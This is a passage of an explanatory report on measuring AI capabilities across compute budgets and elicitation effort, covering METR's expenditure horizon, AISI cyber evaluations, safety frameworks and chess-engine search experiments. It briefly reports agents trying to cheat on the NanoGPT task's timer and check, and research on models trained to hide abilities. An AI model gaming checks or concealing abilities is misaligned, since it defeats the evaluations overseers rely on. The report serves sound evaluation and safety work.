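Extra compute may not be worth using even if it keeps raising the score. METR cites AlphaCode, an early DeepMind system for programming contests, which solved almost no problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million, so doubling the score took a thousand times as many tries. Most users would have stopped long before a million, but someone who badly wanted one particular problem solved might have continued.

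A plateau can also come from the method rather than the model. Brown's slides describe Minerva, a Google model whose score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 33.6% to 50.3% when researchers sampled many answers to each problem and took the most common one. Voting stopped raising the score before 100 answers. Developers later got much further by training models to reason for longer, so a tester who had seen only the voting results would have badly underestimated what more computation could do.

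Brown also treats the expensive end of a curve as a forecast, since an ability that costs $1 million today "might cost $100 next year". That would be a 10,000-fold fall, whereas Epoch AI's range is 9-fold to 900-fold a year. At 9-fold, the same ability would still cost about $110,000 next year. Brown is right that others will later be able to afford what only a rich user can afford now, but the price data suggest this will take longer than his figures imply.

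### Measures taken from the curves

Few people will read a whole curve for every model, so evaluators need ways to summarise one, and METR has drawn up a list of them. Here *s*(*x*) is the score an agent reaches after spending *x*, and *h*(*x*) is the score a skilled person reaches after spending the same amount. Spending can mean money, tokens or time, but money is the easiest to compare between people and machines. The inverse, *s*⁻¹(*t*), is the least the agent must spend to reach a score of *t*.

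| Measure | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | *s*(*x*₀) | The agent's score at a chosen budget *x*₀ |
| Score at the plateau | *s*(*x*) where the slope of *s* drops below a chosen minimum | The score at which more spending adds too little to matter |
| Spending at fixed score | *s*⁻¹(*t*) | The least the agent must spend to reach *t* |
| Returns to spending | change in *s* / change in log *x* | The points gained for each multiplication of the budget |
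| Spending-adjusted score | the *ŝ* for which *U*(*ŝ*, 0) = max *U*(*s*(*x*), *x*) | The free score that a user would value as highly as the agent at its best budget |
| Human-equivalent spending | *h*⁻¹(*s*(*x*₀)) | What a person would have to spend to match the agent's score at *x*₀ |
| Expenditure horizon | the largest *x* with *s*(*x*) ≥ *h*(*x*) | The largest equal budget at which the agent still matches a person |
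| Saving over a person | max of *h*⁻¹(*s*(*x*)) − *x* | The most money that using the agent can save |
| Human-relative cost | *h*⁻¹(*t*) / *s*⁻¹(*t*) | How many times more a person costs than the agent at score *t* |

The utility function *U* represents how much a user values a given score at a given cost. If scores follow a power law, METR would measure returns by the percentage gain in score for a 1% rise in spending.

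The time horizon is a pass-or-fail measure related to human-equivalent spending. Testers pick a reference score *t* for each task, find how long a person takes to reach it, and pass the agent if its score *s*(*x*₀) is at least *t*. The horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the agent passes half the tasks. This measure loses information because an agent that just reaches *t* gets the same credit as one that far exceeds it.

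Human time is also an uneven scale of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for the models than 2-minute tasks. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

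METR doubts that new models merely do the same work for less money, because they also seem to reach scores that older models could hardly have reached at any price. If so, reporting only the spending needed to reach a fixed score would miss part of the improvement.

### Two agents and a person

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Two agents and a skilled person each work on a task with no maximum score.

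| Spending | Agent A | Agent B | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| $1,000 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| $10,000 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| $100,000 | 5 | 9 | 100 |

The person gains a point for every $1,000. Neither agent scores anything below $100. Between $100 and $10,000, their scores follow these formulas:

A: *s*(*x*) = 1 + log10(*x*)

B: *s*(*x*) = 3 × log10(*x*) − 6

The two curves cross at about $3,160. A stops improving at $10,000, and B at $100,000.

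| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at $1,000 | 4 | 3 | A |
| Score at $10,000 | 5 | 6 | B |
| Score at the plateau | 5 | 9 | B |
| Spending needed for 3 points | $100 | $1,000 | A |
| Points per tenfold rise in spending, before the plateau | 1 | 3 | B |
| Human-equivalent of spending $1,000 | $4,000 | $3,000 | A |
| Expenditure horizon | $4,670 | $5,130 | B |
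| Saving over a person | $3,200 | $2,040 | A |

A's expenditure horizon, the budget at which it and the person score the same, is $4,670, the solution of 1 + log10(*x*) = *x*/1,000. Both score 4.67 there, and the person does better with any larger budget. The saving from using an agent is greatest at the budget where another dollar would add as much to the agent's score as to the person's. For A, that budget is $434, which yields a score of 3.64. The same score would cost $3,638 in human labour, so A saves about $3,200. B's saving is greatest at $1,303, where it scores 3.34.

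The last two measures disagree, even though both compare an agent with a person. B stays ahead of the person up to a slightly larger budget, but A's largest lead is bigger. A is the better choice for somebody who plans to hand over to people once the agent slows down.

The customer's needs can also change whether A or B is better. Suppose there is no person to hire and the customer values each point at $1,000. With each at its best budget, A is worth 3.2 free points and B is worth 2.0. If the customer values each point at $5,000, A is worth 3.9 free points and B is worth 4.1.

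Every number in the table is correct, so the developers of A and B could each truthfully advertise their own agent as the better one. Anyone with both curves could see that each developer had left out the budgets at which the other agent does better.

### The expenditure horizon on NanoGPT

METR tried the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It first had to estimate the human curve, so it interviewed two leading contestants about six of their records. These had taken 142 hours in all and cut the training time by a total of 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%.

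For the other records, METR asked the AI model Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort from the code and discussion. Its guesses were too low. For one small change, Opus estimated about 7 hours, but the contestant had spent 40 hours reading and experimenting before submitting it. The corrected estimate was 16 hours for each 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

The records may have taken much more work than METR counted. One of the two contestants said he had also spent about 500 hours over a year thinking and chatting about ideas, which METR left out. Spread across his 18 records, that time would add about 28 hours to each, compared with an average of 24 hours for the six records discussed in the interviews.

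To produce the agents' curves, METR had six models work alone, starting from the March 2026 record. Each model could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 H100 graphics processors for its experiments. In most runs, the experiments took 70 to 90% of the money. METR then reran every apparent improvement at least 40 times.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because their gains were noise. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300, with GPT-5.5 at $2,300 and Opus 4.8 at $3,300. Beyond those amounts, people would have made more progress for the same money. By the end of their runs, GPT-5.5 had cut training time by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would cut it by 4%.

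These horizons depend heavily on the estimate for people, as METR shows by trying two others.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | GPT-5.5's horizon | Opus 4.8's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
| $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

If human labour is 2.5 times cheaper than METR thinks, Opus 4.8's horizon shrinks by a factor of 27. The agents spend a lot before they make most of their gains, and cheaper human workers would overtake them in that early stretch. METR describes the order of the models as roughly preserved, but GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead in the first row. The $14,400 in the last row is more than METR allowed for a run, so METR presumably assumed that Opus would have made no more progress after the money ran out.

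Some of the agents' improvements were of little use to anyone else. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. He especially liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but called most of the changes "fiddling with knobs". He rejected one change, which froze part of the network just before the network reached the target, because it was too closely fitted to that target. In early versions of the task, the agents also tried to cheat, so METR put the timer and the final check where the agents couldn't alter them.

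Other features of the study probably made the agents look worse than they were. METR thinks its scaffold wasted money on experiments, though it doubts that a cheaper one would change the horizons much. The starting record already included some improvements by AI, so part of the easy work was already done. METR had first tried a record from 2024, but the models reproduced later contestants' ideas from memory.

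METR's study also left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, and developers have since released even stronger models. The horizons are a useful demonstration of the method but a poor guide to what agents can do for AI research at the end of 2026.

The study also measured agents working alone, while most researchers use AI as an assistant. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants, randomly assigned to Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so it was about 1.8 times as fast. This comparison fixes the score and measures the working hours needed to reach it. Every participant used AI, so the pilot can't measure how much either model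 helped compared with working without AI.

The expenditure horizon will eventually stop working. If an agent beats people at every budget, their performance curves never cross, so there is no horizon to report. Human-relative cost could still be calculated, because it only requires the agent and people to reach the same score. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were already warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

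### Objections to publishing curves

A curve takes more compute to produce than a single score, but the difference can be small. If a tester makes separate runs at 1 million, 10 million and 100 million tokens, the two smaller runs add only 11% to the tokens used by the largest. McFadyen and colleagues avoid the smaller runs by getting the whole curve from long runs. For each run, they note how many tokens the model had used when it first reached its final score. If one of three runs succeeds at 2 million tokens, another at 8 million and the third never does, the success rate rises from zero to one third at 2 million and to two thirds at 8 million.

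This method saves the most money when answers are cheap to check. On NanoGPT, each point took dozens of reruns. The method also gives no credit for partial progress, so on tasks with graded marks it will understate what the model achieved on a small budget.

Missing records can hinder reporting at many budgets as much as cost does. On one benchmark, Liu and colleagues had to leave two systems out of a chart because one reported no figures for reused text and the other's usage logs were unreliable. They also ended each curve at the point where fewer than half of a system's runs were still going, because beyond it a few long runs would have represented all of them.

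Measuring performance at the largest budgets still takes a lot of compute. A tester with only enough compute for a million tokens can't extend the curve to 100 million by any method, and should publish a curve that stops at one million.

Curves are also harder to read than single scores, and two curves that cross don't give a simple ranking. AISI has a good reason for using a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens when it estimates time horizons. Without it, models succeed so often on the available tasks that AISI can't calculate a horizon. A low limit also keeps models comparable from year to year, as CCRL's old reference processor does for chess engines. AISI warns readers that the limit is low and that it lowers recent models' results the most. With that warning and a second score at a much larger budget, readers have most of the information a curve would add.

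The budget axis needs to be chosen with care, because a model with a higher price per token can cost less to run. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a test of how agents learn unfamiliar games, compares Kimi K3 with Claude Sonnet 5 in the same scaffold. Kimi K3 had the higher price per token, but it used fewer tokens per game session (0.56 million against 0.73 million) and scored higher at a lower total cost.

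On a linear plot of success rate, a rise from 90% to 99% looks the same as a rise from 40% to 49%, though the first removes nine in ten failures and the second only about one in seven. A curve can therefore seem to flatten near the top while the model is still becoming much more reliable. METR suggests plotting −log10(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. On that scale, 90% is 1, 99% is 2 and 99.9% is 3.

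The most serious objection is that a model may work differently if it knows its budget. An agent with a budget of ten million tokens might sensibly use the first two million to read the code, and have no repair at that point. If it had been told that it had only two million, it might have tried a quick repair and succeeded. A curve taken from the long run would then show a score of zero at two million tokens, which would be wrong for anyone who sets that limit. Chess engines also manage their time differently under different limits.

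METR accepts this objection. It thinks testers should ideally tell both people and agents their budget and how they will be scored, but says the size of the effect is unclear. Agents may also stop too early whatever their budget, and METR's scaffold for NanoGPT had to keep prompting them to continue.

Curves from long runs are also flawed because they can never fall. McFadyen and colleagues credit a model with its best answer once it appears, even if the model later replaces it with a worse one. Guedes de Souza and Panisson, who ran each budget separately, found that the answers to between 3% and 19% of questions went from right to wrong at some larger budget. A user who sees only the model's final answer would get those wrong answers.

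A tester can check for both problems with little extra compute by making a few separate runs at the smaller budgets, telling the model its limit each time, and comparing the scores with the curve from the long runs. If the scores are well above the curve, the tester should publish the separate runs for users with small budgets.

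## The case for testing at the highest budget and effort a user could reach

Users with little to spend need scores from small budgets. People who test AI models for dangerous abilities want to know what a user with far more resources could get out of a model, such as a criminal group that can pay for billions of tokens and hire good programmers. They may not learn this from a test that uses less money and effort than the group has.

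In these tests, a success is much stronger evidence than a failure. A model that breaks into a simulated company network once has shown that it can, however small the budget was. If a model fails, the tester learns only that it failed with those tools, instructions and number of tokens.

Suppose a model completes a certain attack in 1% of attempts. A tester who makes ten attempts has a 90% chance of seeing no success at all, while an attacker who makes 300 has a 95% chance of at least one. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the average attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10, so 300 attempts would cost about $3,000. (The attacker also has to get through 299 failures without anyone noticing. That is easy on a private copy of the victim's software and much harder on a live network.)

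The length of each attempt matters too. When AISI and Irregular gave models unusually large token budgets on their private hacking tasks, the newest models, from November 2025, could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators normally allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to move it past a danger threshold.

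### Effort as well as compute

Elicitation effort includes the hours people spend, the prompts and scaffolds they try, the tools they provide and any fine-tuning. A team can use a lot of compute with little elicitation effort, for example by running a model for 100 million tokens on the first prompt somebody wrote.

An attacker pays for compute on every attempt, but a good scaffold only has to be built once. If its maker publishes it, a novice who could never build one can download it. So even a test meant to represent novices should use the best scaffolds available online.

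In chess, much of this kind of work goes into the opening book. A championship team can spend weeks on its book, then adjust the book or the engine's settings between rounds to suit the next opponent. A list of processors doesn't show this work. The preparation makes the program stronger in that match, but lines prepared against one opponent's habits may be useless against another's. Similarly, when AI testers refine a prompt on the same tasks they use for scoring, the gains may not carry over to other tasks.

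Effort is hard to measure. Staff hours don't account for skill, and an experienced engineer may find in an afternoon what a beginner misses in a month. A count of prompts tried treats twenty rewordings of one idea as twenty attempts. It is more useful to record how much each round of work raised the score. If three successive 50-hour rounds take a model from 30% to 42%, 44% and then 44.5%, the team has a reason to stop. If the scores are instead 42%, 53% and 61%, they are still climbing, and 61% is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

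Even a score that has stopped rising may show only that the team has run out of ideas for one kind of method. Hofstätter et al. (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, tested this with models trained to hide an ability. On multiple-choice questions, the right prompts restored the ability, but steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked. A tester who spent a year on prompts for that task would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't do it. These models were built as hard cases, so ordinary ones may be easier to elicit, but the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever testers can do it.

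Outside testers often can't fine-tune a model because they don't have its weights (the numbers that training produces). The forum post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* therefore puts much of the duty on developers. It asks them to fine-tune, to test a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, and to publish enough detail for outsiders to judge how good the elicitation was.

### AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments

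In July 2025 the UK institute published a summary of its own rules for this work, AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. It describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and says methods were often inconsistent and hard to carry over from one model or task to another. The rules come as a checklist. In roughly the order a researcher would need them, they are:

1. Establish a baseline, so that there is something to compare improvements with.
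2. Decide what type of analysis the experiment needs.
3. Run a small pilot study.
4. Try the methods that might help. These include prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, scaffolds, and groups of models that criticise one another.
5. Look for egregious failures and fix them.
6. Keep information about the test tasks from leaking into the tuning, and allow for differences between the two sets of tasks.
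7. Record the results in a shared format, including methods that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

The fifth step takes judgement. A tester should repair a crashed tool, because an attacker would do so in minutes. But a model that keeps losing track of its plan has a real weakness, and a tester who corrects it by hand during the final test is doing part of the model's work.

For the sixth step, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, recommends dividing the tasks into three sets with no overlap (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). Testers explore freely with two to five tasks, tune their prompts and settings on 70 to 80% of the total, and use the remaining 20 to 30% only for the score they report. They should also log every change, the reason for it and its effect. The guidance is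 mainly for automatically marked question sets, but the paper says much of it applies to agents as well.

With 100 tasks, a team might explore with 3, tune on 72 and keep 25 for the final test. If it tries 20 equally good prompts, each able to solve half the tasks, luck will typically move each score on the 72 tuning tasks by about 6 points. The best of the 20 will then look about 11 points better than it is, assuming luck affects each prompt independently. The score on the final 25 tasks is free of that bias but quite imprecise, because luck typically moves a score on so few tasks by about 10 points. This split is only a starting point, and a team with 1,000 tasks could tune on 100 and keep nearly all the rest for the final test.

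### How much effort changes scores and costs

AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Elicitation can change the cost of a test by an even larger factor. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes how the Exgentic project spent $22,000 running different agent configurations on identical tasks and found that the most expensive cost 33 times as much as the cheapest. The article attributes the spread to the choice of scaffold, but if the configurations also used different models, differences in token prices would explain part of it.

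*Work Agents* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, describes a cleaner comparison. The HarnessTax study ran the same model in different scaffolds and found that cost could differ substantially even when success rates were close.

More spending doesn't guarantee a better score. The table gives some results that the Hugging Face article quotes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tests agents and tracks what they cost.

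| Benchmark | Agent | Cost of the run | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web (web browsing) | Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 | $1,577 | 40% |
| Online Mind2Web | SeeAct with GPT-5 Medium | $171 | 42% |
| GAIA (general assistance) | HAL Generalist with o3 Medium | $2,828 | 28.5% |
| GAIA | A different agent | $1,686 | 57.6% |

A tester who had only the third row could truthfully report a very large budget and still miss half of what agents could do on that benchmark. HAL also found that a higher reasoning-effort setting lowered accuracy in most of its runs, so using the highest setting does not prove that elicitation was good.

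Testers can also mistake luck for a better scaffold. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), repeated runs of the same configuration often differed in whether the agent met the minimum standard for a task. A measure of agreement between runs was 0.86 overall but 0.73 on an astronomy task.

Unequal effort can also distort comparisons between models. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*, AISI found open-weight models, which anyone can download, about seven months behind the leading closed ones on one hacking test. AISI cautioned that it hadn't tuned the open models for the test and may have slightly underestimated them. The real gap may therefore be a little shorter, which matters to anyone using the estimate to plan defences.

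### Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google released Gemini 3 Deep Think without its own model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. On ARC Prize's harder puzzles, Deep Think cost about 95 times as much per task as Gemini 3 Pro. If Deep Think is essentially Gemini 3 Pro with far more inference compute, Google could argue that Gemini 3 Pro's card already covers it. That argument would be sound only if Google had tested Gemini 3 Pro for dangerous abilities at something like Deep Think's budget.

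Noam Brown argues that a model's ability depends on its budget, which suggests that the missing card for Deep Think is part of a larger problem. Customers can already run Gemini 3 Pro many times and combine the answers, so its danger tests should have covered that much compute whether or not Google ever sold Deep Think. Writing a card for every product wouldn't help if the tests behind the cards all stopped at a low budget. A card for Deep Think would still have been worth having, because Google may know ways of using the extra compute that its customers don't.

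### What the safety frameworks say

Several AI developers have published frameworks that name dangerous abilities and say what they will do if a model acquires one. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, says the company cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. But some thresholds imply a budget. The one for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns what the model could enable a well-resourced team to do, such as "a program with millions of dollars available" and support from recent PhDs. The lower threshold, for known weapons, concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree.

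Another of Anthropic's thresholds includes a price, so a tester can't apply it without measuring cost. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)". If those employees cost $1 billion a year, a model that did the same work for $4 billion would cross the threshold, and one that cost $10 billion would not.

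One way for a model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity is to be able to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, "given only a high level desired goal". The definition sets no cost limit, so a $50 attack and a $5 million attack would count equally. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says the company's tests should approximate everything an adversary could extract from the model, using the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses.

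The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less demanding. The company says it tries to give models suitable scaffolding and other aids so that its tests also cover the systems people are likely to build with those models.

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity (results that hold outside the test) and reproducibility, as the International Network notes. Under the July 2025 text, testers should also use state-of-the-art elicitation, adjust test-time compute among other things, and match the elicitation that realistic misusers could manage.

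OpenAI's wording and the EU's can lead to different tests. The best available scaffold may be beyond the reach of a realistic misuser, which would make OpenAI's standard stricter. The wording on elicitation also leaves the tester to choose the number of tokens or dollars, so two developers could both claim to follow the EU code with budgets that differ a hundredfold. A reader could compare their results only if both published their budgets.

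### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports a test of dangerous AI capabilities and what the test cost. Two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help, although it had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them.

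| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |

The figures are from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The fastest run cost an estimated $50.

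At $168 a run, almost anyone who had the model without its safeguards could afford such an attack. A reader who wasn't told the costs might have assumed that only a government could. The dollar figures cover only the use of the model, not the work that went into the scaffold or the other expenses a real attacker would have.

Twelve successes out of twelve are strong evidence of a high success rate. If the true rate were below 78%, a run of twelve would happen less than 5% of the time. But the network was easier to attack than a real one, because nobody was actively defending it and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

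The budget matters most for GPT-5.6 Sol, because more money or a better scaffold might overturn the finding that it can't break into this network. Neither would weaken the finding that the two newer models can. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", one level below "Critical". To judge whether Zero Energy supports that rating, a reader would need to know how many tokens the model had and whether it was still making progress when it stopped.

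### How high to go

Testing at the highest reachable budget has no natural stopping point. A million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, and no tester will make them all. More effort won't establish a firm upper limit on what a model can do either. The forum post *When does capability elicitation bound risk* points out that even fine-tuning can fail to reveal an ability. For instance, a tester who trains a model to imitate human experts may miss that it would do better with a strategy no human would use.

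No test can prove that a model lacks an ability, but testers can ask what a particular attacker could do. AISI notes that malicious users differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their access to compute. A tester can choose one attacker, such as the team with millions of dollars that Anthropic describes, and estimate the budget and effort it would bring. The result of a test at that level applies to that attacker and to any weaker one. If the tester can't match that budget, they have to predict the result from cheaper runs.

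Irregular has suggested another way to choose a budget, based on the cost per success. AISI explains that this cost is high at very small budgets, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests looking for the budget where the cost per success is lowest.

The budget that uses the fewest tokens per success can be too low for a test of whether a model is dangerous. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. If every attempt uses its full budget, a success takes an average of 40 million tokens at the smaller limit and 167 million at the larger one. A tester who chose the smaller limit for that reason would report a success rate of 5% instead of 30%. Tokens per success is the right measure for a criminal who will take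 any victim, but the highest success rate it can reach matters more to a government agency that wants to get into one particular network.

### Who can afford the tests

Testing at large budgets is expensive, mainly because a reliable result takes many tasks and several attempts at each. Hugging Face puts one run of GAIA with a leading model at up to $2,829 and one full run of PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce research papers, at about $9,500. HAL spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine benchmarks once each, and running each test eight times would cost about $320,000.

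Cost is a weak excuse for the largest developers. The same article estimates that training a leading model costs $50 million to $100 million, so even the $320,000 is less than 1% of the training cost. University researchers, journalists and some government institutes can't afford it, and they have the most reason to check what developers say about their own models. The International Network acknowledges the problem but leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

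Developers can save money by first running part of a benchmark and running the rest only if the model comes close to a worrying level, as described in *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Using fewer tasks in the first stage is sensible, but using fewer tokens per task is risky, because the model in AISI's illustration would then score 5% and might never reach the second stage. A tester with only 500 million tokens will usually learn more about danger from ten hard tasks at 50 million tokens each than from 250 tasks at 2 million each.

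Building a test can also cost more than running it. Twelve runs of Zero Energy at the median cost come to about $2,000. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, with help from the security company SpecterOps. Testers who had already paid for that work would have saved little by cutting the token budget.

### Comparing models that got different treatment

If testers give each model its own prompts and scaffold, a higher score may reflect more skilful testers rather than a more capable model. This doesn't matter much for many tests of dangerous capabilities, because testers need to know whether a model has crossed a threshold, not how it ranks against other models. The International Network recommends always scoring answers the same way, but allowing different prompts and settings when the aim is to find out what each model can do.

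The objection has more force when a developer judges a new model safe by comparing it with an old one, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as a common method. If the new model scores consistently lower than one already judged safe, the developer can infer that it is safe too. Suppose the old model scored 40% two years ago in a simple scaffold, and the new one scores 55% in a much better scaffold. The new model may be no stronger. To find out, the developer has to rerun the old model in the new scaffold, much as the SSDF plays old chess programs against new ones on newer machines. If the old model now also scores 55%, the new one is no more dangerous by this comparison, but the developer should also reconsider whether the old one was ever safe.

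### Expensive abilities become cheap

Testers have a reason to pay for a result even when only a rich user could afford it today. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) estimated that thorough and timely evaluation might cost millions of dollars a year. He argued that the expense was worthwhile because the price of a given level of performance falls so fast. If nobody runs the expensive tests now, society may have little warning before many people can afford the same abilities.

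In AISI's hacking tests, for example, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, The Decoder reports. This 71-fold difference overstates the saving if DeepSeek's model gets less far with the same number of tokens. On tasks that both models solved reliably, the cost per task was about $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a 45-fold difference.

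Open weights strengthen the argument because a company can't refuse dangerous requests or close an attacker's account once people have downloaded the model. If open models are about seven months behind closed ones, an expensive test on the day a closed model comes out gives defenders roughly seven months to prepare. If testers wait until the same test costs a dollar, attackers will already be able to run a comparable model themselves when the result comes in.

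## How much playing strength faster hardware adds

Whether a hardware rule is worth having depends on how much an engine gains from a faster machine. If doubling the machine's speed adds 100 Elo, an entrant with eight times the speed of an otherwise equal rival gains 300 Elo and can expect to score 85% against it. If a doubling adds only 20 Elo, the expected score is 59%, and a good opening book might cancel the advantage. Programmers began measuring the gain in the late 1970s and argued for decades about whether it shrinks as machines get faster.

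### Belle's matches against itself

Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Labs built the chess machine Belle. In an experiment Thompson published in 1982, Belle searched to a fixed depth and played a copy of itself that searched one ply less. Five matches of 20 games each covered depths from three to eight plies. The four-ply version scored 16 points out of 20 against the three-ply version, and the five-ply version scored 14.5 against the four-ply version. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) gives the average gain as 246 Elo per ply, with no decline at any depth.

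A ply is an awkward unit because searching one ply deeper takes several times as long. If each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by about 5.5, a common assumption at the time, searching one ply deeper in the same time requires about two and a half doublings of speed. The gain is then about 100 Elo per doubling.

Condon and Ken Thompson followed this in 1983 with a larger tournament, in which six versions of Belle, searching from four to nine plies deep, each played 20 games against each of the others. Each extra ply added 217 Elo on average, with a slight hint of smaller gains from six plies upwards.

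At 100 Elo per doubling of speed, a programmer who borrowed a machine ten times as fast would gain over 300 Elo without improving the program, so programmers had a strong reason to look for faster machines. *The 2022 World Computer Chess Championships* credits the 1982 paper with accelerating the hardware race, which ended with Deep Blue's roughly 500 custom chess chips. Ken Thompson later recalled estimating that a search of 12 or 13 plies would be enough to compete for the world title.

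However, 20 games are too few to show whether the gain was shrinking. Chance typically moves the score of a 20-game match by nearly two points, so the difference between 16 points and 14.5 could easily be due to luck.

### The search for diminishing returns

Several programmers repeated Ken Thompson's experiment with their own engines and got similar results. Hitech, Phoenix and The Turk gained between 195 and 228 Elo per ply, at depths of up to nine plies. Most programmers had expected extra search to help less and less, but in The Turk's matches the deeper version's score rose a little from six plies onwards. However, these matches had only 16 to 80 games each, and when Heinz re-analysed them he concluded that none could show whether returns were diminishing.

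In 1997, Robert Hyatt and Monty Newborn tried a method that didn't require playing any games. They had Hyatt's engine Crafty search 347 positions to a depth of 14 plies and recorded how often its preferred move changed with each additional ply. Newborn had suggested in 1985 that a move found by a deeper search should be better than the one it replaces. If so, an engine whose preferred move keeps changing is still gaining from the extra depth. Crafty's move changed in about 15% to 17% of positions at each depth from nine to 14 plies, with hardly any decline.

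Heinz (1999) repeated the experiment with his own engine, DarkThought, and found an average rate of 16% at depths of 11 to 14 plies. The rate dropped to 13.7% at the last ply, but this may not be the start of a decline. Heinz had 343 positions after removing duplicates, so the drop amounts to about eight positions, and chance alone typically moves the count by six or seven.

Between 30% and 50% of the new moves were moves the engine had never preferred at any earlier depth. In the rest, it went back to a move it had already preferred and dropped. Heinz explains in *Experimental Results* that this typically happens when several good moves have nearly equal scores. Returning to an earlier choice in this way probably adds little strength. Heinz also counted Crafty's moves again from Hyatt and Newborn's results file, and his totals differed from their published totals.

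Deeper searches of more positions revealed that the chance of finding a new best move declines with depth. Steenhuisen (2005) ran Crafty to 20 plies, and also searched 4,500 opening positions to 18 plies. The chance fell exponentially with depth, and fell faster in positions near the end of the game.

All these studies counted how often a deeper search changed the program's move, not whether it improved results. Heinz had meanwhile gone back to playing matches. The earlier matches had too few games, so he ran a much larger set with Fritz 6, a leading commercial program, and reported the results in 2000. As in the Belle experiment, each version played against one that searched one ply less, although Fritz could still extend or cut short individual lines. He also had the eight-ply version play an identical copy, with one always White and the other always Black, to check that the opening book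 was fair. White scored about 52%.

The matches in Heinz's first report had 1,050 to 3,000 games each, and he later brought every match up to 3,000. Haworth's *Self-Play* (2003) gives the final results. The last column is the deeper version's wins divided by its losses.

| Depths in plies | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo gain | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 1,686 | 915 | 399 | 159 | 4.2 |
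| 7 against 6 | 1,643 | 1,066 | 291 | 169 | 5.6 |
| 8 against 7 | 1,457 | 1,212 | 331 | 137 | 4.4 |
| 9 against 8 | 1,433 | 1,235 | 332 | 134 | 4.3 |
| 10 against 9 | 1,252 | 1,451 | 297 | 115 | 4.2 |
| 11 against 10 | 1,124 | 1,525 | 351 | 92 | 3.2 |
| 12 against 11 | 1,059 | 1,592 | 349 | 84 | 3.0 |

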